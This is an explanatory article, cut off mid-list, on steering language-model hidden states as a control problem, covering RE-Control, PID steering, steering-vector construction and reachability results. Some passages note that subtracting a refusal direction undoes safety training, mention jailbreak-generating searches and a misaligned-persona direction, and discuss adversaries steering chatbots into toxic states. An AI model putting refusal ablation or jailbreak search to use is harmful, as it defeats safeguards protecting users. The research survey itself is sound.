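# Steering a language model's hidden states as a control problem, compared with fine-tuning

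## What is controlled: states, inputs and goals in a language model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its hidden states while it runs, leaving its weights unchanged. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The weights and hidden states are the numbers that determine the next token. The weights, several billion of them in a mid-sized model, are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The hidden states, also called activations, are temporary, and the model computes new ones for each text. Developers who want a model to be more helpful, or less likely to explain how to commit a crime, usually change the weights by further training, called fine-tuning.

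Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers on steering hidden states and closely related methods, most of them less than a year old at the time. They distinguished this approach from fine-tuning and from prompting, which changes only the input text. Researchers initially assumed that a concept such as honesty corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. They found the direction by comparing hidden states on honest and dishonest text, then added a vector along it whenever the model ran. They decided how large to make the vector, and whether to change it as the text developed, mostly by trial and error. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, deals with such decisions. Applying it requires defining the system's state,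 its inputs and what counts as success.

### From hidden states to a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each. In Llama-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Write x_i(k) for the hidden state of token i as it enters layer k. Leaving out some normalisation steps, each layer performs two additions:

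a_i(k) = x_i(k) + Attention_k(x_1(k), …, x_i(k))

x_i(k+1) = a_i(k) + MLP_k(a_i(k))

Attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each hidden state. It compares the query of token i with the keys of all tokens up to i, and returns an average of their values, weighted toward the best matches. The MLP, a small network within the layer, then processes each token separately. The layer adds its result to the incoming vector instead of overwriting it, so a steering edit that adds a vector to x_i(k) has the same form as the contribution of one more layer.

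The model keeps the keys and values of past tokens in memory to use when processing later tokens. After the last layer, it multiplies the newest token's hidden state (the pre-logit state, o) by a matrix W. The product, W·o, contains a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three words and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model either draws a token at random with these probabilities or takes the most likely one. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the process until it produces a special end-of-text token.

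Fine-tuning changes the weight matrices used in all of these steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes prompts paired with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first requires a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to score finished responses. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the weights in small steps to make high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model and trains directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the original model as the reference. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for any of the three. It freezes the large matrices and trains a small addition to each, the product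 of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, an addition of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

### The model as a controlled system

Control theorists describe a system that moves in steps with one equation:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t), ω(t))

Here s is the state, u the control input, ω the noise, and f the rule that produces the next state. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, fit a transformer to this equation. The time t counts generated tokens. The state has two parts, the stored keys and values, h(t), and the pre-logit state, o(t). The prompt fixes the starting state, and the token that the model happens to draw, y(t), plays the part of the noise. An ordinary language model has no u at all. Kong and colleagues add one to each part of the state:

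y(t) ~ softmax(W(o(t) + u_o(t)))

h(t+1), o(t+1) = f(h(t) + u_h(t), y(t))

In this notation fine-tuning replaces f and W and leaves u at zero, while steering keeps f and W and chooses u.

Two consequences follow from the equations. First, o(t) does not appear on the right-hand side of the second line, so an edit to the pre-logit state can influence later text only through the token it helps to select. If the model would have drawn that token anyway, the edit has no effect on later text. An edit to the keys and values stays in memory and acts on every token that follows. So does an edit to a hidden state in an earlier layer, because the layers above it compute their keys and values from the edited vector. Second, W(o + u) equals Wo + Wu, so adding a constant vector to the pre-logit state shifts each vocabulary token's logit by a fixed amount, regardless of context. If the shift adds 2 to the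 logit of the third word in the example above, the probabilities become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, and the same increase applies at each later token.

### Open and closed loop

Control is open loop when the input follows a schedule fixed in advance. It is closed loop, or feedback control, when the input depends on the state that the system has actually reached. A system with a single number for a state is enough to show the difference. Let x measure how formal a text is, let the desired value be 10, and suppose that

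x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + u(t) + d

where d is a disturbance that the designer did not foresee. If d is zero, a constant input of u = 2 holds x at 10, since 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10. Now let d be −1: something about the prompt keeps pulling the text towards slang. The open-loop controller goes on supplying 2. A closed-loop controller measures x and supplies 2 + K(10 − x), where K, the gain, sets how hard it reacts to an error.

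| Step | Open loop, u = 2 | Closed loop, K = 0.6 | Closed loop, K = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 7.56 | 8.76 | 8.89 |
| 4 | 7.05 | 8.75 | 10.22 |
| Eventually | 5 | 8.75 | ever wider swings |

Feedback cuts the final error from 5 to 1.25 without any knowledge of the disturbance. Some error remains because this kind of controller corrects in proportion to the error, so it would apply no correction if the error were zero. Engineers call this remainder the steady-state error. The last column shows the danger of a high gain. Above 1.8, each correction overshoots by more than the one before, and the controller drives the system away from its target.

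Steering with a vector of fixed strength is open loop because it adds the same vector whether the text is already polite or becoming abusive. This is Kong and colleagues' main criticism of earlier methods. Their own method, RE-Control, computes a new edit from the current state at each token.

### Two clocks

So far t has counted tokens, but a second line of work counts layers. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats one pass through the network as the process to control, with the layer index k as time, and explicitly contrasts this with earlier token-level work. Because both lines of work use the same terms, readers can easily mistake a result about control across layers for one about control across tokens, or the reverse.

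| | Token clock | Layer clock |
|---|---|---|
| One step | one generated token | one layer within a single pass |
| State | stored keys and values, plus the pre-logit state | the hidden states entering layer k |
| Rule for the next state | the same network at every step | a different layer, with its own weights, at every step |
| Randomness | the sampled token | none from sampling; the analysis adds a disturbance term |
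| Number of steps | open, until the end-of-text token | fixed, for example 32 |

On the token clock, a language model has feedback even without a controller, because each token it produces becomes part of its input. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) attribute the model's non-trivial dynamics to this loop. A feedback controller on the token clock adds to the loop by making edits that depend on the text or state so far. On the layer clock, Nguyen and colleagues define the error at layer k as the difference between the mean hidden state over texts with the wanted property and the mean over texts without it. The common steering vectors are this difference times a constant, so they count as proportional controllers, like the one with gain K above. Nguyen and colleagues' own method, PID steering, adds one term for the error accumulated over earlier layers and another for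 how fast the error is changing.

Kong and colleagues describe the same fixed vector as rigid, while Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a feedback signal. Both descriptions are defensible, but the second needs qualification. The averages come from training texts, before anyone uses the steered model. In some versions, the vector for layer k accounts for edits already made in earlier layers, so it corrects for their average effect. But the vector stays the same whatever a new prompt does to the hidden states, so the control is open-loop for the individual user.

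"Stability" also means different things depending on whether steps are counted in layers or tokens. Nguyen and colleagues prove input-to-state stability across layers, which means that the error stays bounded if the disturbances do. Such theorems describe long-run behaviour, but a real model has only a few dozen layers. To show this behaviour, they used a randomly initialised 150-layer network alongside Qwen2.5-3B, a trained open model. This kind of proof also does not establish whether the hundredth sentence a model writes will still make sense. That depends on stability across tokens, where a small error can change one token and everything after it, and the state itself grows with each step. Soatto and colleagues identified stability as an important open question but did not address it.

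### What the controller is for

A controller also needs a goal, and the literature uses three kinds.

The goal may be a reward to maximise. Kong and colleagues choose the inputs that maximise

E[R] − λ·Σ‖u(t)‖²

where R is the score of the finished response and λ sets the price of large edits. The score can come from a reward model or from a simple rule, such as 1 for a summary of fewer than ten words and 0 for anything longer. Either way it arrives only when the response ends, so a controller that acts at every token needs some prediction of the final score from an unfinished text. The second term is there because a reward has no natural stopping point. More is always better, and a large enough edit may find states that score well while the text falls apart, a failure known as oversteering.

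A setpoint is a desired value for some measured quantity, so it defines where steering should stop. The controller subtracts the measurement from the setpoint and acts to reduce the difference to zero, which means that overshooting counts as an error just as falling short does. The difficulty is in choosing the setpoint. In layer-by-layer steering it is usually the mean hidden state of a set of example texts, so its quality depends on those examples.

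Many safety requirements fit neither form. A chatbot only has to stay out of a certain region; it need not be as non-toxic as possible. Soatto and colleagues compare this to obstacle avoidance in robot path planning. In their formulation, an adversary chooses prompts to bring the model into a set of toxic states in as few turns as possible. The designer gets a second input, which should delay that moment for as long as possible while disturbing harmless conversations as little as possible. This input can act before the text crosses the boundary, because one can estimate from a half-finished sentence how likely it is to end up toxic. Soatto and colleagues did not expect to solve the resulting optimisation for real models without further assumptions, such as linear dynamics. They also argue that the boundary has to be learned from examples of toxic text, because a model that has never seen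 any recognises it less reliably and the adversary succeeds sooner.

### Which outputs can an input reach?

Norbert Wiener made feedback the founding idea of cybernetics in 1948, as Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) recount in *When control meets large language models*. They also describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure in which PPO is usually used, as a control loop, with the language model as the system, human feedback as the signal and reinforcement learning as the controller. This is a fair description of training, but the loop no longer operates afterwards, because the weights stay fixed whatever text the model produces.

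Control while the model runs came later. Kong and colleagues trace it to the plug-and-play text generation of Dathathri and colleagues (2020), which used a separate classifier for each desired attribute and perturbed the model's activations so that the text matched that attribute better. In 2023, two groups asked which outputs the available inputs can reach, as control theorists usually do before they build a controller. Both groups used the prompt as the input, not an edit to the hidden states.

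Soatto and colleagues call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce it almost surely in finitely many steps. They define "meaningful" sentences as those assembled from pieces of text on the internet, which excludes the vast majority of token sequences. They derive conditions for controllability and conclude that a well-trained chatbot meets them. This conclusion rests on the postulate that one can effectively invert a well-trained model's map from meanings to meanings to find the prompt behind any output. Soatto and colleagues call this postulate the "most fragile element" of their analysis and consider a direct test infeasible. Their experiments instead examine whether a language model can score finished answers as a reward model does.

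The second group, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, did measure reachability, on a much smaller target. They took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and searched for a short string to put in front of each passage so that the model's likeliest next token became a chosen one. The models were Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. With at most ten added tokens:

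- the token that really came next in the article was reachable more than 97% of the time;
- each of the 75 tokens that the model already rated likeliest, over 25 passages, was reachable at least 85% of the time;
- a target from anywhere in the vocabulary, likely or not, was reachable 46% of the time on Falcon-7b.

These figures are lower bounds, since the search can fail even when a suitable string exists. The third figure is the most surprising. Among the targets the search reached, unlikely tokens did not need longer prompts than likely ones, and adding four tokens sometimes made one of the least likely continuations the most likely.

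Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what a prompt of k tokens can make a single attention layer output. The layer's output is a weighted average, so it is the sum of a part from the fixed text and a part from the k added tokens. If the fixed text's part has a component at right angles to the desired output, the added tokens have to cancel it. They can cancel at most k times a constant, which depends on the layer's weights and the size of the token vectors. If the component is larger than that, no prompt of k tokens produces the desired output. The theorem does not extend to a whole transformer.

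These results show only that some input leads to some output, so they aren't evidence that alignment is achievable. Alignment requires acceptable responses, hundreds of tokens long, to prompts that nobody chose in advance, including prompts from people who want unacceptable responses. Bhargava and colleagues looked one token ahead, and their search was given the target at the start. For the longer strings, it used an algorithm designed to write jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a safety-trained model produce what its training should prevent. Soatto and colleagues conclude that a skilled adversary can steer a chatbot anywhere if its designer can.

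Reachability is an even weaker assurance for edits to hidden states. Adding a large enough vector to the pre-logit state will make almost any single token the most likely, but this doesn't show whether any edit can improve the answer while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measures control over whole responses. It uses a third kind of time step, the conversation turn, with the user's messages as the control input. In its main test on language models, the user asks for a story at a given level of formality between 0 and 1, a scoring network rates the result, and the user then reports both the requested level and the level produced. A level counts as controllable if at least 90% of opening conversations can reach it. Without worked examples in the request, none of three open models of 3 to 4 billion weights covered the whole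 range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Even when told the exact error, the models overshot the requested level and did not settle on it. Larger models did better, but without examples Qwen at 14 billion weights still missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels picked at random.

Results differed on other tasks. Gemma3-4B, for example, was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for a text of a given length. Cheng and colleagues attach statistical guarantees to their estimates of what is controllable, but they state that each guarantee holds only for the openings, inputs and scoring rule used to make the estimate. If any of these changes, one has to measure again.

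## Making a fixed steering vector and setting its strength

A fixed steering vector is the open-loop baseline for more elaborate controllers, many of which start from a vector made the same way. Making one requires a few hundred prompts, a record of the hidden states they produce, and several choices, some of which matter far more than one would expect.

### From contrasting prompts to a direction

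The prompts form two groups, one with the wanted concept and one without. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) start from 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. Half of the prompts begin with an extra instruction. When the concept is fear of marriage, this instruction tells the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. The model then reads all the prompts, and for each prompt the researchers save the hidden state of one token at each layer.

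For any one layer this gives a set H₁ of hidden states with the concept and a set H₀ without it. The difference of means is

d = mean(H₁) − mean(H₀)

The usual alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that estimates from a hidden state h how likely the concept is to be present:

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training finds the weights w and the offset b, and w is used as the steering vector. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) scales the vectors from every method to length 1 and chooses each vector's sign so that hidden states with the concept score higher along it.

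Inference-Time Intervention (2023) took its steering vector from the weights of a classifier. Activation Addition (2023) needed only two prompts and subtracted the hidden states of one from those of the other. Contrastive activation addition (2024) averaged such differences over many pairs of prompts, which largely cancels out the quirks of any single pair.

The difference of means and a probe can give different directions, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and two polite texts produce (2, 5) and (6, 5) while two rude ones produce (−1, 1) and (3, 1). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Scaling it to length 1 gives d = (0.6, 0.8). A probe that separates the groups by the widest margin points along (0, 1) instead, because the groups are fully separated in the second entry but their ranges overlap in the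 first. The angle between the two vectors is about 37 degrees.

The probe's direction is better for recognising politeness, but steering along it misses part of the difference between rude and polite states. Adding 5d moves the average rude state exactly onto the average polite one. Moving the average rude state 4 units along the probe's direction gives (1, 5), which the probe classifies as polite, although both polite texts had a first entry of at least 2. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the mean of differences is the optimal vector for moving negative examples towards positive ones. In its experiments on multiple-choice questions and open-ended text, this vector also outperformed classifier weights on most tasks.

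However, an average can hide how much the individual differences vary in direction. Suppose each polite text above is paired with a rude one. If (2, 5) is paired with (−1, 1) and (6, 5) with (3, 1), both differences are (3, 4). If the partners are swapped, the differences become (−1, 4) and (7, 4), which are 74 degrees apart but still average to (3, 4). *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the individual differences point in similar directions and when the two groups are further apart. Researchers can check both conditions using hidden states they already have, so they can spot a poor vector before generating text with it.

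### Adding the vector or projecting it out

With a direction d of length 1, addition replaces each hidden state h by

h′ = h + α·d

where α is the steering strength. A positive α promotes the concept and a negative one suppresses it. Projection removes whatever the state contains along d:

h′ = h − (d·h)·d

The table applies both to a new hidden state, (3, −1), using the difference-of-means direction from the example.

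| Edit | New state | Amount along d | Length | Angle to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, −1) | 1 | 3.16 | 72° |
| Add, α = 2 | (4.2, 0.6) | 3 | 4.24 | 45° |
| Add, α = 5 | (6, 3) | 6 | 6.71 | 27° |
| Add, α = −2 | (1.8, −2.6) | −1 | 3.16 | 108° |
| Project out | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 | 3 | 90° |

Addition moves every state by the same amount, while projection subtracts each state's own component along d. Projection is therefore technically a feedback controller with a setpoint of zero, although its direction is fixed. Zero can be a poor setpoint. In the example, rude texts average 1.4 along d and polite texts average 6.4, so projection leaves a text slightly "ruder" than the typical rude one. Projection also has no strength to tune and cannot promote a concept.

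Both edits can undo safety training as easily as support it. If d represents refusal, subtracting it makes a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

### Recursive Feature Machines and 512 concepts

A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary between the two groups. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) replaced the probe with a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which can learn a curved boundary and still yields a single vector to add. A later version appeared in *Science* in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.

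An RFM works in rounds:

1. It predicts the label of a hidden state x from the labels of the training states z that resemble it. The measure of resemblance is exp(−√((x−z)ᵀM(x−z)) / c), where c sets how quickly it falls with distance. At the start M is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally.
2. At each of the n training states it computes the gradient g of the prediction, meaning the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. It then sets M to the average of the gradients' outer products, (1/n)·Σ g·gᵀ.
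3. It fits the predictor again with the new M, so that differences along influential directions now weigh more, and repeats.

The steering vector is the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive. For a linear predictor w·h + b, the gradient is w everywhere, so the procedure returns the direction of w. It improves on using w directly only where the predictor's decision boundary is curved. Beaglehole and colleagues extract one vector per layer, multiply it by a strength, and add it to the hidden state of every token.

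The *Science* study covered 512 concepts in five classes. Examples in MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* include fears (of marriage, of buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful), attachments to places (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace). Finding and applying a vector took less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor and required fewer than 500 training samples, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. The team worked with open models such as Llama and DeepSeek and could not test closed ones such as Claude. Among the models they tested, they "observed that newer and larger LLMs were more steerable".

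That observation is encouraging for anyone who hopes to steer stronger models, but a model can look hard to steer because the recipe suits it badly. The follow-up by Davarmanesh and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. (Radhakrishnan is an author of both studies, so the follow-up is not an independent check.)

### Which token, which layers

In Llama's chat format, every prompt ends with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. These tokens are convenient places to record a hidden state because attention gives them access to information from the whole prompt. They are also identical in every prompt, so the tokens themselves contribute nothing to the difference between the groups.

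Davarmanesh and colleagues changed only the token, keeping the model (Llama-3.1-8B), the prompts and the RFM procedure the same. The table gives the share of concepts they steered successfully, meaning the responses showed the concept.

| Token | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
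| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

The *Science* study used the closing marker throughout. With that token, nine in ten fears look impossible to steer. Using the token two positions earlier makes three in four of them steerable, but makes moods harder to steer. Davarmanesh and colleagues found a similar pattern with difference of means and with linear probes, so the RFM is not the cause.

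The best token can also differ from layer to layer, and four tokens over 32 layers allow 4³² combinations, far too many to try. They instead took the token at each layer with the most attention to the added opening (last row of the table), assuming it had picked up most of the concept. They also replaced the labels 0 and 1 with the token's amount of attention to the opening, since the same instruction affects some prompts more than others, and steered only the layers where this attention was significantly high. With all three changes, steering worked for about 95% of the 512 concepts on the same 8-billion-weight model.

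Earlier work mostly chose layers by hand or by grid search. Some researchers steer nearly all layers and others only a few, and no setting has become standard. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for the side effects of steering, therefore rebuilds five popular methods from interchangeable parts, so that researchers can vary one choice and hold the rest constant. Without this control, an apparent difference between two models may come from steering them at different token positions. This could explain part of the advantage of newer and larger models.

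### Setting the strength

Since d has length 1, α is the distance the edit moves the hidden state. No theory gives the right value, so researchers usually test a series of strengths. They generate responses at each strength on a validation set of prompts that were not used to make the vector, then score each response for how strongly it expresses the concept and for general quality. They pick the strength that gives the most of the concept before quality drops too far, and report results on a third set of prompts.

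*A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* reports that steering vectors tended to degrade a model's performance, often badly, and that many papers did not measure this or measured it too leniently. It recommends measuring quality by running small versions of standard benchmarks and checking perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, on well-written conversations. Anthropic saw the same side effect when it steered Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 against traits such as sycophancy. In a passage quoted in ZME Science's *Anthropic says it's "vaccinating" its AI with evil data*, the company said that steering after training made the model "less intelligent".

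The range of usable strengths can be narrow. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to make Llama 3.1 8B obsessed with the Eiffel Tower, using a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break hidden states down into many separate features. The best strength was about half the typical length of a hidden state at the steered layer, and only strengths close to that worked well. This was one concept in one model, but the typical length of a hidden state is a sensible unit for strength, because a strength of 5 changes a hidden state of length 10 proportionally far more than one of length 100.

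Even in the right unit, a strength that works in one setting rarely works in another. Beaglehole and colleagues had to vary it by concept and by model. The right strength also depends on how many layers are edited, because each edit stays in the hidden state and later edits add to it. Adding the same direction at strength 0.5 at all 32 layers of a model would produce a total edit of strength 16, not counting how the layers react to the edits. This is presumably why Davarmanesh and colleagues, who steer many layers at once, give typical strengths between −1 and 1.

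Part of the difficulty is that raising α changes both the direction and the length of the hidden state. In the table of edits above, an increase from 2 to 5 turned the state further towards d and made it much longer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* argues that steering methods differ mainly in how they combine these two effects. Critics of plain addition say the text deteriorates because the edited states are longer than any that occurred in training. They propose spherical steering, which rotates the state towards d and keeps its length. It has done better than addition on several benchmarks, but *A geometric account of activation steering through angle*, a companion post, points out that the studies behind it never properly tested whether keeping the length constant caused the improvement.

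Searching for a good setting also takes a lot of computation. Ten strengths, four token positions and 32 single layers already give 1,280 settings for one concept, and testing each one means generating and scoring whole responses. The chosen setting is then used for every prompt, although the same vector affects some prompts far more than others.

### Does a direction stand for one concept?

So far, we have assumed that increasing a steering vector's strength gives more of the same concept until the text breaks down. This assumption comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents high-level concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, has split the hypothesis into two claims. The first, "intensity as scaling", is that a longer vector along a direction means more of the concept. The second,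 "composition as addition", is that the sum of two vectors represents both concepts together.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built a counterexample to each. For the first, he found a single direction v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding αᵢ·v steers a model for a different task at each strength, and only for that task. One of the four tasks is to write with negative sentiment. For the second, he found two vectors that each steer well for a different task, and whose sum steers for a third task unrelated to either. The experiments used common language models and ordinary steering goals.

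It is not hard to see how a network could respond like this. Let r be the amount of a hidden state along some direction, and consider

max(0, r − 1) − 2·max(0, r − 2) + max(0, r − 3)

This sum is zero up to r = 1, rises to 1 at r = 2, and is zero again from r = 3 onwards. The MLP in each layer computes sums of roughly this type, so later layers can respond to one band of strengths and no others. Some similar sums are nonzero only when two vectors are present together. This doesn't show whether Hewitt's vectors work in exactly this way.

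Hewitt used gradient descent, rather than averages of hidden states, to find vectors that make the desired responses likely. He added a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. One objection is that a space with thousands of dimensions may well contain odd directions that a difference of means would never produce, and that he found them only because he searched for them. Hewitt anticipates this objection and rejects it. He sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural, since an average of high-dimensional hidden states is odd too, and he cites evidence that vectors found by gradient descent steer better and do less damage. He argues that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it and show that the definition rules out his counterexamples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist.

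He is right about where the burden of proof lies. But the experiments establish that such vectors exist, not that they are common, and Hewitt himself allows that some directions may be truly linear. He also grants that additive steering and linear probes work well. The evidence for this is considerable:

- Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues subtracted hidden states without an instruction from hidden states with it, and the resulting vectors made four models follow constraints on format, length and word choice more closely.
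- In GPT-4o, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) identified a "misaligned persona" direction. Steering towards it amplified misaligned behaviour and steering away from it suppressed that behaviour, as a dial should.
- Beaglehole and colleagues detected hallucinated answers in one benchmark with 92.0% accuracy by linear regression on a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The RFM reached 91.6% on its best single layer, and GPT-4o, asked to judge the same answers, 65.2%.
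- The same group added vectors for two concepts and got both, for example dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. They also note that two earlier studies had tried to combine vectors and failed.

Recent work on neurons offers less direct evidence for the same conclusion. Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but parts of the reaction overblown. A neuron is a single unit, whereas a steering vector affects thousands of entries at once, so Goodfire's estimate is compatible with Hewitt's untidy directions.

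The hypothesis is therefore still a good way to find vectors that work. But Hewitt's experiments show that we can't infer "this direction is politeness" from "this vector produces politeness at strength 4". A test at strength 4 doesn't guarantee what happens at 3 or 6, and two vectors that passed their tests separately need another test together. This is a particular problem for a feedback controller, because it raises the strength when it measures too little of a concept. With a vector like Hewitt's, the higher strength may produce something else altogether. The validation set therefore has to cover the whole range of strengths the controller can apply, and the scoring has to include checks for behaviour nobody asked for.

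## Training a value function and editing the state at every token

RE-Control computes a new edit to the hidden state at every token instead of using a fixed vector. It chooses each edit using a value function, a small network that estimates from the partial response how good the finished response will be. The accuracy of these estimates limits how well the method can work.

### From one score at the end to a value at every token

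The controller maximises E[R] − λ·Σ‖u(t)‖², as before. Kong and colleagues set the reward to zero at every token except the last, so a 100-token response gets 99 zeros and one score, which does not show which words helped.

The value V(s) of a state s is the score the model will get on average if it carries on from s without edits. To illustrate their method, Kong and colleagues use a response that begins "Hacking a bank account". If the next token is "requires", instructions follow. If it is "is", the response goes on to call hacking illegal. Suppose that responses with "requires" score 1 on average, that responses with "is" score 4, and that the model picks "is" with probability 0.21. The value of the state is then 0.79 × 1 + 0.21 × 4 = 1.63. This is the Bellman equation at work, which makes the value of a state the average of the values of the states that can follow it:

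V(s(t)) = E[V(s(t+1))] before the end of the response

V(s(t)) = r at the end-of-text token, where r is the reward model's score

Training turns the two lines into targets for a network:

1. The unedited model writes one response to each training prompt.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the researchers save the hidden state at every token.
3. The network learns to predict the score at the last token and, at every earlier token, its own prediction for the token after it.

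The loss is the squared difference between prediction and target. Each update treats the target as a constant, so earlier predictions move towards later ones and never the reverse.

If a three-token response has a score of 6 and the network starts by predicting 0 everywhere, only the last state has a target other than 0 at first. Once the network predicts 6 there, the state before it gets a target of 6, and so on back to the beginning. Training on responses of up to 128 tokens is faster than this example suggests because the network uses the same weights for all states, so what it learns at one position carries over to similar states elsewhere. Kong and colleagues trained the network for 100 passes through the data. With two or three layers of 4,096 units, it has at most about 34 million weights, less than half a percent of the language model's.

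### One round of improvement

In control theory, a policy is a rule that maps states to inputs. Policy iteration finds a good policy by repeating two steps until the policy stops changing. The first step evaluates the current policy by solving the Bellman equation, and the second changes the policy so that it picks the input with the best expected value in each state. Kong and colleagues start from the policy of never editing the state and perform each step only once, because they want to stay close to the original model.

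The drawback is that V estimates the expected score assuming no further edits, although the controller will keep editing. Suppose a cautious opening always leads to a score of 5. A bolder opening leads to 10 if the model finds the right next word, which it does 30% of the time, and to 0 otherwise. V is 5 for the cautious opening and 3 for the bold one, so the controller steers towards the cautious one. But if a later edit could raise the chance of the right word to 80%, the bold opening would be worth 8. A second round of evaluation would reveal this. Kong and colleagues leave further rounds to future work.

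### Gradient ascent on the hidden state

When the model runs, the controller sets u to zero at each new token and then repeats one update n times:

u ← u + α·∇V(s + u)

The gradient ∇V is the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest, and α is the step size. The update has no penalty weight λ. Instead, a small α and a limited n keep the edit small, because its length can't exceed α × n times the largest gradient along the way. Kong and colleagues used the validation set to choose 30 updates of step size 0.5 for one model and 200 updates of step size 0.2 for another.

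Here is the bank example again, with a state of only two entries, which are the logits themselves: 1.3 for "requires" and 0 for "is". These give "is" its probability of 0.21. The two continuations differ by 3 points, so each entry of the true gradient at the start has a size of 0.21 × 0.79 × 3, which makes the gradient about (−0.5, 0.5). The true gradient changes as the probabilities change, but the table holds it constant, so each update of step size 0.5 adds (−0.25, 0.25) to the state.

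| Updates | Logit of "requires" | Logit of "is" | Probability of "is" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 30 | −6.20 | 7.50 | above 0.9999 | 4.0 |

After four updates, the model still samples "requires" one time in three, and in those cases the edit has no effect. Edits to the stored keys and values would last longer. Kong and colleagues describe how a value network could read these, using a learned vector to attend to the keys and average the values, and they expect this to improve performance. But in their experiments they train the value function on the pre-logit state and edit only that state, so each edit affects later text only through the next token.

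In one example, a user asks for the easiest way to lie one's way to the top of an organisation. Vicuna-7B's answers with and without RE-Control share their first 16 words, which say that there is no easy way, and diverge after the word "as". The unedited model then lists tactics such as inflating one's accomplishments, while the steered model explains that people expect leaders to be honest.

The gradient can also mislead because the value network sees only the pre-logit state and learns from unedited responses. In those responses, the state reflects all the text so far, so a harmful prompt leaves traces in it and may well precede a low score. The gradient can therefore point partly towards better next words and partly towards states that look as if they came from a more innocent prompt. Moving the state in the latter direction raises the predicted score without changing the prompt, so it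 may not improve the response. Kong and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

### Tests against prompting, a fixed vector and controlled decoding

The main test used HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness with 161,000 training and 8,550 test samples. Each sample has a prompt and two responses, one of which people preferred. Kong and colleagues steered two open chat models, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, and compared RE-Control with three alternatives that also leave the weights alone:

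- Prompting adds a sentence saying that the assistant gives helpful, detailed and polite answers.
- The fixed vector comes from a linear regression that predicts the reward from the hidden state.
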